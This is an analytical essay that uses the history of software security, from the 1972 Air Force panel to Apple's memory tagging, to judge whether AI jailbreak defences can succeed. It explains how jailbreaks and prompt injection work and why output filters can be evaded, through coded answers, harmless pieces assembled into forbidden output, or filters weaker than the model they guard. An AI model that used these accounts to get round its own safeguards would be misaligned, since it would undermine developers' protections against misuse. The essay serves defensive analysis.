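# Computer security history as a precedent for defending AI models against jailbreaks

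## Jailbreaks, software exploits and the argument from precedent

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building a weapon. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey of these attacks, traces the word to bypassing security restrictions on mobile devices, particularly Apple's, to gain control that the maker had withheld. Developers block one jailbreak and users find another, much as attackers have been breaking into software and programmers repairing it for more than fifty years. Software never became secure against every attacker, but banks and hospitals run on it, and some kinds of flaw that once seemed permanent have become rare. Whether AI safeguards will follow a similar course depends on how well the history of software security predicts the future of AI.

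### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop misuse of a model, and a deployed chatbot usually has several. In refusal training, the developer shows the model many requests it should decline and adjusts its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its output) until it declines similar requests too. Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and block what looks forbidden. Monitoring is slower because the developer searches records of past use for signs of misuse, and can shut out an account days after the conversation. Access rules determine who may use a model.

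Security engineers call such layering defence in depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* illustrates it with the usual picture of Swiss cheese slices, in which each slice covers holes in the one before. An attack succeeds only where the holes line up, and in early 2026 attackers could still find such gaps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high, and users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. There is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world use.

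Most of these layers disappear with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Users run it on their own machines, where no classifier or monitor operates unless they install one, and they can train it further to remove the refusals.

Jailbreaks also vary in how many requests they work on. Many work on only one. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new method for each question. Adaptive attacks are the hardest test of a safeguard because attackers design them with knowledge of how it works. A safeguard that stops all of last year's jailbreaks may still fail against them.

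People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material a model reads, against the user's interest. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter is the user and the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the target is the developer's policy. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. The two problems also need different remedies. A model that could tell perfectly which words came from its user and which from a document would be much less vulnerable to prompt injection. This ability would not help against jailbreaks, because the user is entitled to give instructions and the only dispute is over which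 of them the model should follow.

### One flaw in one program

A single programming mistake can introduce the vocabulary of software security. Computer memory is a row of numbered slots. Suppose a programmer writes a theatre booking form that sets aside eight slots for the customer's surname. The ninth slot holds the number of free tickets the theatre owes that customer, normally zero. The programmer forgets to have the program check the length of the name. When a customer named Featherstone books a seat, the program writes the first eight letters in the slots set aside for them, then continues past the eighth slot and overwrites the ticket count with the ninth letter.

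The eight slots are a buffer, and writing past their end is a buffer overflow. This is a type of memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Ms Featherstone meant no harm, but the missing length check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using it, in this case a nine-character name whose last character the computer will read as a large number of tickets. The theatre's software supplier can issue a patch, a corrected version of the program that checks the name's length. If someone collects free tickets before the supplier has a patch, the vulnerability is a zero-day.

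The supplier could instead leave the check out and have the program store the ticket count in a different, randomly chosen place each time it starts. Long names would still spill over, but an attacker would no longer know what they would overwrite. Security engineers call this a mitigation because it makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. A structural change goes further and removes a whole class of attack. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, block every write past the end of a buffer, so a programmer who forgets the check can't introduce this flaw.

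Most of these words transfer easily to AI, but "patch" is harder to apply. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) adopts a broad definition of a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a stated or implied security policy. If a model refuses a request and then answers a reworded version of it, that behaviour is a vulnerability and the rewording is an exploit.

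### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

Musser and colleagues reported on a workshop that research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Companies already handled software flaws with public catalogues of known vulnerabilities, severity scores, and rules for telling a supplier about a flaw before making it public. The participants considered whether the same procedures would work for flaws in AI systems.

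Musser and colleagues list four differences that complicate the answer. First, the flaw in the ticket form sits in one place, and a careful reader of the code could find it. A flaw in a trained model arises from the interaction of the training data with the training method, so there is no faulty line to find, and nobody can test every possible input. Second, a length check costs little and leaves the form working as before, whereas repairing a model may mean retraining it, at considerable expense and with some loss of performance on innocent inputs, and may not be feasible at all. Third, where a company retrains its model constantly or runs many locally adjusted versions, an attack or a remedy may work on one version and fail on the next. Fourth, it is often unclear what counts as an attack. Sunglasses can defeat facial recognition whether or not the wearer wants them to. Jailbreaks have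 the same problem, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in identical words.

The participants therefore expected developers to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online more often, and to put more effort into mitigation and less into removing flaws. They still did not think the differences were large enough to justify separate procedures. They were thinking of an earlier generation of attacks, most of which had happened in research settings. These were mainly altered images and sounds that fooled recognition systems, poisoned training data, and private data reconstructed from models. Testing inputs and recognising an attack are, if anything, harder with a chatbot, because it accepts any text.

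In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, as he had seen many security professionals do. In SQL injection, an old attack, text typed into a web page reaches the site's database and runs there as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it marks some words as instructions and others as data. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection.

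The same article also uses the history of SQL injection, but for another purpose. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears that companies building AI into everything will repeat the first half of that history. He therefore accepts the precedent for how companies behave but rejects it for what engineers can fix. These views are consistent, but they mean that there is no single answer to whether AI security is like software security.

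### Predicting from similar cases

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reprints an account of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on a team writing a new school curriculum. Kahneman asked a colleague who knew the field how similar projects had fared, and learned that about 40% had failed. The colleague rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Kahneman came to see the record of similar projects as the right basis for the forecast, though he admitted that he did not act on it. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. They set aside the details of their own project and count how often similar ones succeeded or failed.

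Kahneman had an obvious reference class to use, but often there are several, and they lead to different predictions. If jailbreaks are like SQL injection, they should nearly disappear after some bad years. If they are like spam, whose senders have been trying to evade filters for decades, there is no clear end to the problem. They might also be like the altered images that fool recognition systems, a problem that Musser and colleagues call pervasive and hard to remedy. In each case, someone chooses an input to get past a barrier, and the bare facts don't show which comparison is right.

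Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) describes how the probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies the event. He argues that the problem also arises for rival interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief, although many had thought it arose only for those who define probability as frequency within a class. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid it by calling the number a personal judgement. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers some help to those who make many predictions at once, but concedes that statistical tools cannot settle the individual case. Forecasting jailbreak defence is closer to the individual case, because there is only one short history to learn from, whereas a car insurer can learn from thousands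 of drivers.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, rejects estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, partly because no reference class exists for such an event. Jailbreaks, by contrast, have already happened in large numbers, so anyone can check a forecast about them against the record. But choosing a reference class for jailbreaks still requires an argument by analogy.

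Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the form of such arguments. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or one like it. Here the source is software security and the target is jailbreak defence. Both good and bad analogies fit this form, and counting similarities does not tell them apart. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody infers from this that lines of equal length do too.

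Bartha's own test requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the further feature being predicted, and no critical difference in the target that would break that connection. When the prediction is about the outcome of a history, the natural reading is causal, meaning that the shared features must have produced the outcome. Bartha allows exceptions, such as Benjamin Franklin's prediction that metal points would attract lightning. Franklin based it on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, without knowing of any causal link. He could propose an experiment to settle the matter, but the equivalent experiment for AI safeguards would take decades.

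Differences between two cases deserve as much care as similarities, because some differences strengthen the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer, and so less like Antarctica than Mars is today, but this difference makes it a better candidate for life because cold makes survival harder.

### The argument

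With those tests in hand, the argument from precedent can go into numbered form.

1. Defenders of software never reached worst-case security, in which no attacker within a stated class can succeed, however well they choose the attack.
2. Software stayed usable anyway.
3. Structural changes did what patching could not: they removed whole classes of flaw.
4. Jailbreak defence resembles software defence in the respects that produced 1, 2 and 3.

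Therefore jailbreaks will persist, safeguards can still be worth having, and lasting gains will come from structural change.

Historians could check the first three premises. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which has to hold separately for each outcome because the outcomes had different causes. Even if it holds, one should not expect the argument to produce a percentage. Kenny Easwaran remarks in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* that arguments by analogy are much weaker than statistical ones, and people typically use them when they do not yet understand a subject well enough for anything better.

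The prediction that jailbreaks will persist has the firmest support. Software stayed breakable in large part because a program accepts more inputs than anyone can test, while an attacker needs only one that works. This is true of language models to an extreme degree. They are also harder to repair than ordinary programs, which makes the analogy less exact but the conclusion more likely. Some researchers reach the same conclusion without relying on the history of software. *Data Security in Large Language Models* treats jailbreaks as a persistent weakness inherent in systems that people control by prompts, and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* calls them unavoidable. The software record doesn't support a claim as strong as "unavoidable", because SQL injection turned out to be largely preventable.

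Whether safeguards are worth having despite this depends on how much harm a failure does. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and refund the customer, and a company with good backups can restore its files. But nobody can take back working instructions for a biological weapon once a model has given them out. The precedent may therefore hold for fraud but not for the misuse that worries developers most.

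The hope for structural change is the least certain of the three predictions. Past successes show that such changes work where engineers can find them, but not that one exists for language models. SQL injection had a single root cause that engineers could design away, and David C doubts that prompt injection has one they can remove. He advises putting the limits outside the model, in ordinary code that restricts what the whole system can do, regardless of what the model outputs. This helps when an attacker wants an assistant to send emails or move money. It helps far less against a jailbreak, where the harm is often in the answer itself.

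## Worst-case security and its limits

Whether AI safeguards could ever reach the worst-case security that software never had depends on what exactly the term means. The definition needs a class A of attackers, a rule for deciding whether an attack has succeeded, and a number ε (epsilon), the largest chance of success the defender will tolerate. A system has worst-case security if, for every attacker a in A,

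Pr[a succeeds] ≤ ε.

The class A specifies how much computing power attackers can use, how many requests they can send, and what they know about the defence. A guarantee against attackers who send at most a thousand requests doesn't cover one who sends a million or steals the model's parameters.

A test on a fixed set of attacks measures the average success rate of the attacks somebody happened to collect, not worst-case security. If a safeguard blocks 990 of 1,000 collected jailbreak attempts, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who finds out which ten got through will use one of them, and any other attacker can keep trying. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 attempts, 95% after 300 and 99% after 460. Blocking 99.9% of attempts only makes the search ten times longer. Real attempts aren't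 independent. Minor variations of one bad idea may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

Even if the safeguard blocks all 1,000 attempts, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on attempts of that kind is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting through within 1,000 tries. The calculation does not cover kinds of attack missing from the test set.

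A single guess at a 128-bit secret key has about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of being right, and a billion billion guesses raise that chance only to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. Guessing more times makes no practical difference, so an attacker has to find a better method.

### Why no virus detector is perfect

Some worst-case guarantees are impossible for any program to provide. Fred Cohen proved this for virus detection with a short argument by contradiction in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and later published the proof in a journal article, *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

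1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, and it answers "virus" if the program infects others and "safe" if it does not.
2. D is itself a program, so another programmer can put a copy of it inside a new program, P.
3. P runs D on P's own text. If D answers "virus", P stops and does nothing. If D answers "safe", P infects another program.
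4. Suppose D answers "virus". Then P infects nothing, so P is not a virus and D is wrong.
5. Suppose D answers "safe". Then P infects a program, so P is a virus and D is wrong again.

A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Cohen concluded that some virus will get round any particular detection scheme, but also that some scheme will detect any particular virus. The program that defeats a detector varies with the detector, and another detector may catch it easily.

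Cohen's result is related to Rice's theorem. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do when they run and only some programs have it. Infecting files is one such property. A program that carries out some computation Q, which touches no files, and then infects a file is a virus only if Q finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore be used to determine, for every such Q, whether it finishes, but Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do that in general. The same argument applies to deleting a file or sending out a password.

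### What the theorems leave open

The proof depends on the attacker's freedom to write P, so it doesn't apply to a machine that can't run arbitrary programs. Cohen's example is a system whose only command displays a file. Nobody can modify anything with it, so no virus can spread. Cohen thought such restrictions might suit a fixed database or a mail system, but certainly not people who develop software. Isolating computers from one another also works. Cohen called this the only provably safe policy at the time, but thought it unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from the work of others.

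The theorem allows a detector that never lets a virus through, provided it also rejects some harmless programs. Cohen was wary of such cautious rules because each unjustified refusal makes a system less useful, and he expected the refusals to accumulate until users could share very little.

Neither theorem prevents a proof about a particular program, especially a program written with a proof in mind. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 seL4's developers published a machine-checked proof that its several thousand lines of C do what a formal specification describes. According to their paper, the proof also rules out whole classes of common error, including buffer overflows. The mistake in the theatre's booking form cannot occur in the parts of the kernel that the proof covers.

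The guarantee holds only under the conditions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions in the ARM version must be correct, and the proof leaves out about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or behave correctly. The proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still infer something from how long an operation takes. The logic must also be consistent and the proof checker must work, but the developers worry much less about those two. These assumptions limit the class A in the definition, which excludes anyone who tampers with the chip.

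### Proofs about filters for language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this kind of argument to chatbots. By censorship they mean any method a provider uses to restrict a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set. Since models can read and write programs, a filter may have to judge what a program would do, which is undecidable in general by Rice's theorem. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real answers and computers are finite.

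They therefore prove a second result, for answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite an answer in whatever code the user specifies, that the user can decode it, and that the filter receives only the finished answer and has no access to the code. It also requires the filter to treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden. Under these conditions, the filter must permit either every answer or none.

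The deduction is sound, but it depends mainly on the requirement that the filter reject harmful text in every possible code. A weather forecast could be a poison recipe in some code, so the filter would have to reject the forecast too. A filter that also checks the request might detect the instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover filters that check both the request and the response, or methods that inspect the model's internal workings. Another exception is a model restricted to answers that the provider has approved in advance, though such a model is little more than a lookup table.

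They also point out that a user may be able to assemble forbidden output from permitted pieces, at least if they already know how the pieces fit together. A better classifier would not solve that, because each piece is harmless by itself. They conclude that providers should treat censorship as a security problem and manage it with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their argument on how much computation a filter can do. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it guards, as it must to keep running costs low, and that there are many different innocent prompts. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. Under these assumptions, there is a model with a supply of harmful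 prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. A further theorem, which applies only where harm is difficult to recognise, shows that a filter on outputs can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. Where harm is easy to recognise, they grant that an output filter is trivial to build.

Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that no fast filter is guaranteed to work for every model, but it leaves open whether a particular model and filter are safe together. They constructed a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem, reporting that jailbreaks will always exist where safety gets less computing power than capability.

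Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts (programs that handle digital money) that people considered a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. Later attacks on chatbots have given their view some support. According to Quanta Magazine, within months other researchers drew on their argument to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by exploiting the gap in power between filter and model.

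Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more from fewer assumptions. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute where Apostol Vassilev works, announced that he had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. That may well be true, but the proof doesn't establish it. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that, for any checker, there is a true statement about some forbidden prompt that the checker cannot verify. The statement is about how long a program must be to print the prompt, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying the statement. The theorem applies equally to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which no attack can get past.

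None of these theorems gives an attacker a working jailbreak or an estimate of how long it would take to find one. Cohen's P requires a copy of the detector, and people have bought antivirus software for decades although everyone in the field knows it is imperfect. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists several other tasks in malware analysis that no program can do without error, then discusses what analysts can do in practice. The theorems do limit what a developer can promise. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a low-compute external filter will stop every attacker, whatever model it guards. Developers would have to measure whether it stops a person who has a few hundred attempts and an account they can close.

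### Cryptography as the better precedent

Cryptography did reach something like worst-case security. For centuries people invented ciphers, trusted them because they could not break them, and then learned that somebody else could. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, later one of Ball's co-authors, and Silvio Micali defined exactly what a cipher should achieve. The definition is now usually stated as a game. The attacker chooses two messages. The defender encrypts one of them, chosen by coin toss, and shows the result to the attacker, who has to say which message it was. Random guessing wins half the time, and the cipher is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power wins with a probability above ½ + ε.

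The designer of a cipher then looks for a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could win the game more often could use the same method to solve a well-known mathematical problem, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. If mathematicians have tried for decades to solve that problem quickly and failed, there is good reason to trust the cipher.

A reduction makes security depend on a single assumption, but that assumption can be false. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically no problem has been proved hard in the required way. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, a machine that nobody had yet built (AI Frontiers, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*). In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers testing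 unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect NIST's newer standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

Cryptographers can thus replace a failed assumption and keep the definition. They can also describe a weakness precisely. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that an AI-discovered attack on the newer standards would take a quantum computer far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Cryptographers will call a cipher broken on slight grounds, but they do not regard these standards as broken.

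Some important ciphers have no reduction. AES, which encrypts much of the world's stored data and internet traffic, owes its reputation to surviving more than twenty-five years of expert attacks. In July 2026 an AI model found an attack on a reduced version of AES and another on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had deployed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presents both attacks as cryptography research working as it should. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) likewise argues that such stress-testing strengthens cryptography.

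AI developers do something similar when they invite outsiders to attack a safeguard. But cryptographers have the advantage that they can often see at once whether an attack has worked. For example, anyone can run the code for the attack on HAWK and check that it recovers the keys, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

### The missing definition of harmful help

Cryptography's success did not spread to the rest of computer security. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, revisits a warning from 2010 that cryptography is badly suited to stopping viruses, worms, stolen card numbers and network break-ins. Encryption keeps a secret from people who don't have the key. It helps much less when the attack comes through an authorized person or program, and a jailbreaker is usually an ordinary user of the chatbot.

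The deeper difficulty is deciding who has won. In the encryption game, the referee only has to compare the attacker's guess with the coin, but in a jailbreak game the referee would have to decide whether an answer counts as harmful help. The referee can't decide that from the text alone, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question. How much an answer helps depends on what the person already knows, what they could find in a library, and which other answers it will be combined with. People also disagree about what is harmful and change their minds, and Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine that human values "seem to be a moving target".

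Researchers who prove theorems about filters have to work around this gap. Vassilev remarks that no universal definition of bad output exists, and counts as bad whatever the provider's policy forbids, so the definition is only as precise as the policy. Ball and colleagues assume a "harmfulness oracle", a function that rates how harmful each output is but is unavailable to both the model and the filter. This assumption is enough to prove a limit, but developers can't build a filter with an oracle they can't consult. Cohen had met the same problem with viruses. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Since perfect detection was impossible, Cohen thought the remaining task was to define illegitimate use in a way that a computer could easily check.

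A poor specification would also undermine any later proof. Even seL4's developers warn that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover. A proof that a chatbot never gives an answer its specification forbids would be of little use if the specification left out the dangerous answers.

However, developers don't need a general definition of harm. They can begin with narrow harms, some of which are much easier to define. A specialist can usually judge whether an answer contains complete instructions for making one of a fixed list of chemical weapons. If the answer is a program for breaking into a certain kind of server, a tester can run it against an isolated copy. A single failure in these cases may also do lasting damage, so the harms that most need a guarantee are among the easiest to define. Partial instructions, substances missing from the list, and background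 explanations that save an expert a month of work are still hard to classify. A longer list would cover more of these cases, but it would also block chemistry students.

Even a good definition would not provide a reduction, because nobody has identified a hard mathematical problem that a person would have to solve to jailbreak a chatbot. At best, a narrow definition would make a safeguard's security comparable to that of AES, with clear rules for what counts as a break and trust that grows as attacks fail. But AES has stayed the same since it became a standard in 2001, while developers replace their models every few months, and a new model has no record of withstanding attacks.

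## Attack and defence in software since 1972

Ordinary software changes almost as often as AI models do, but people have been attacking it for much longer. The first premise of the argument from precedent is that software's defenders have never reached worst-case security. Memory errors, web browsers and malware each have a long enough history to test this premise.

### Memory errors

In 1972 a panel planning computer security research for the US Air Force described how users could take over the large shared computers of the time. Many people ran programs on one machine, and the operating system had to keep those programs apart. In one such system, a routine that moved data between a user's memory and the system's own did not properly check where the data would end up, so users could overwrite part of the operating system with their own code and seize control of the machine.

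The panel recommended building a new system around a small kernel that would check every access to programs and data, and estimated that a prototype would cost $8 million over six years. Engineers would also have to verify the kernel, but the panel noted that nobody had yet proved the correctness of a program longer than a few hundred lines, and that even a minimal secure system would need ten to a hundred times as many lines. The seL4 proof came 37 years later. Other flaws on the panel's list already had simple remedies. For example, programs could read data that earlier users had left in memory. Erasing the data would have fixed this, but most users did not want to pay for the extra computer time.

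On the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm began copying itself across the internet, which then had about 60,000 machines. It broke in partly through a buffer overflow in a small program that answered enquiries about a computer's users. It also guessed passwords and used a testing option that many administrators had left on in their mail software. Spafford estimates in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) that it affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines. Researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within 12 hours, and by the next evening they had patches for all the flaws the worm used. But the C programming language still came with standard routines that copied text into a buffer without checking whether it would fit, and programmers kept using them. Spafford counts hundreds of new buffer overflow vulnerabilities over the following 15 years.

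Since nobody could find every missing check, engineers looked for ways to make overflows less useful to attackers. Most exploits in the 1990s targeted the return address, which records where a program should resume after a subtask and is often stored close to the subtask's buffers in memory. By overflowing a buffer, an attacker could overwrite this address and make the program run the attacker's own code. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) proposed placing a random number between the buffers and the return address. The number is called a canary, after the birds that miners took underground. The program checks the canary before it uses the return address, and shuts down if the number has changed.

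Cowan and colleagues wrote that their method "virtually eliminates" buffer overflow vulnerabilities, and it stopped every attack they tried. They assumed that an overflow writes bytes in sequence, so it can't reach the return address without changing the canary. One of the attacks they tried targeted something other than the return address, and it failed only because adding the canary had shifted the layout of memory.

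They had announced the method in December 1997, and Newsham (1997) replied the next day on Bugtraq, a security mailing list. Newsham pointed out that canaries protected only the return address, so an overflow could still change other data, such as the record of a user's privileges. A second flaw might also reveal the canary to the attacker. Newsham expected such defences to reduce the number of attacks and gain time until attackers became more sophisticated. A canary would not have helped the theatre, because Ms Featherstone's ninth letter changes the ticket count and does not reach a return address.

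Non-executable memory stops attackers from running code they have sent, because the processor lets a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. Large programs already contain so much code that attackers learned to combine pieces of it for their own purposes, whereas the designers had assumed that attackers had to bring their own. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, reports that software could even put such attacks together automatically. Browsers were a further difficulty because they turn the scripts on web pages into machine code as they run, and so need memory that they can write to and then execute.

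To reuse a program's code, an attacker has to know where it is. Address randomisation, the mitigation the theatre's supplier might have chosen, hides the locations of both code and data, and it works as long as they stay secret. Older 32-bit computers had so few possible locations that attackers could find the right one by trial and error. In 2004 researchers got past the defence on a web server in 216 seconds on average, though a critic complained that their test conditions unrealistically favoured the attacker. Newer computers have far more possible locations, but attackers don't need to guess if they can get the program to reveal an address. According to Szekeres and colleagues, attackers can turn any memory error into such a leak.

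Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can go next. Before the program jumps to an address it has read from memory, it compares the address with a list of permitted destinations that the compiler made in advance. The compiler can't predict exactly which destination the program will need each time, so the list has to include more than one, and an attacker may find a useful destination on it. The check also misses attacks that change only data, like the one on the ticket count. In its original form it slowed programs by about 15% on average and 45% at worst, and few products used it in 2013. Hardware later reduced the slowdown from such protection, and in 2018 Apple began building a related check into its phone chips.

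Speed largely determined which defences people used. Canaries slowed programs by less than 1% and non-executable memory by almost nothing, and both became standard. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely did. Most Linux distributions, for instance, left the main part of each program at a fixed address, because moving it would have slowed programs by about that much. Researchers had already built tools that stopped every memory error by checking each access, provided that all parts of a program used them. These tools more than doubled running time, so software stayed open to memory attacks partly because complete protection was too slow. In AI, by contrast, nobody knows of a safeguard that would stop every jailbreak and still leave a useful chatbot, however much it slowed the model.

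Szekeres and colleagues left new hardware out of their comparison because they thought adding features to processors was unrealistic. Apple then spent five years doing so before announcing Memory Integrity Enforcement for the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. Privacy Guides' *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS* (2025) judged it the most relevant part of that year's launch for journalists, activists and other likely targets of spyware. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system that gives each small block of memory a secret tag and allows access only to requests with the matching tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next stops the program. When a program reuses a block, the tag changes and outdated references no longer work.

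The tags have to stay secret, like canaries and random addresses before them. Researchers had already found a way to infer tags on Google's Pixel phones from small differences in timing, and Apple designed its chips to avoid such differences. Apple's own team of attackers worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. They tried to get exploit chains (series of exploits that together take over a device) from real spyware working again, but failed with every chain, even when they substituted new vulnerabilities for the old ones. The system does not stop overflows inside a single block, however. The theatre's overflow might therefore still work, since a programmer could easily keep a customer's surname and ticket count in the same block. Apple says such flaws are extremely rare and seldom enough for a complete attack.

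In May 2026 the security company Calif reported the first public exploit of the macOS kernel to work despite the new protection. A researcher found the flaws on 25 April with help from Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit gives full control of a Mac to an attacker who can already run programs on it, but it does not break into phones remotely. It changes only data, the kind of attack Newsham had warned about in 1997. Calif remarks that nobody meant the protection to be hacker-proof, and Apple acknowledged in its announcement that perfect security doesn't exist. The exploit is consistent with Apple's finding that the old spyware chains stopped working, but it shows how quickly experts with a capable AI model can find a new attack.

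Each of these mitigations removed something attackers had relied on, and each time some attackers found a way to do without it. The earlier defences remained useful because attackers now had to get past several. In 1988 one overflow was enough to take over a machine, whereas in 2025 attackers sometimes needed three or more vulnerabilities to take over a phone.

### Web browsers

Browsers are especially exposed because they run code from every website a person visits. In the 2000s criminals began to use drive-by downloads, in which a web page exploits a flaw in the browser and installs malware without the visitor's consent. Even a respectable newspaper's page could do this if it showed a malicious advertisement. By about 2010 people with little technical skill could rent an exploit kit, a package that checked each visitor's browser and add-ons for known flaws and used a matching exploit.

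Most of the flaws these kits exploited already had patches, but many users had not installed them. Browser makers responded with automatic updates. Google's Chrome has updated itself in the background since its release in 2008. Automatic updates and the disappearance of vulnerable add-ons such as Flash left the kits with fewer and fewer victims, and they declined in the second half of the 2010s. But updates can't stop a zero-day, so attackers who could find or buy one still had a way in. Old code also remained a problem after people stopped using it. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) lists four zero-days in Internet Explorer, as many as in any year since Google began tracking them, although the browser's share of users was still falling. Three of the four reached victims through Office documents or other files, because Windows still contained the browser's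 code.

Since 2007, contestants at the Pwn2Own contests have won prizes for publicly breaking into software with the latest patches, including browsers. The makers then receive the details so they can fix the flaws. Szekeres and colleagues rated Chrome among the most secure browsers, but contestants exploited it four times in 2012 at Pwn2Own and a companion contest. Memory errors remained the main weakness in 2021, when they accounted for 72% of the advisories that Zero Day Initiative, the contest's organiser, published and for 13 of the 14 Chrome zero-days that Stone lists for that year.

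A successful contest entry disproves worst-case security, but contestants choose their targets and prepare in advance, and the list of winners doesn't show whether an entry took a week or a year. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of zero-days for Google, offers better evidence of progress. Browsers made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, far less than in 2021 and 2022. Some attackers still broke out of the sandbox, the restricted compartment in which a browser runs code from websites. In the cases the review examined, they used flaws in the operating system or in software for the graphics chip, and none used a general flaw in the sandbox itself. Charrier and colleagues take the decline as a sign that browser makers' work has been effective, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

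### Malware

Malware often gets onto a computer without exploiting any flaw, because attackers can persuade people to run it. Defenders therefore have to recognise harmful programs, which is closer to what an AI classifier does than to what a memory tag does.

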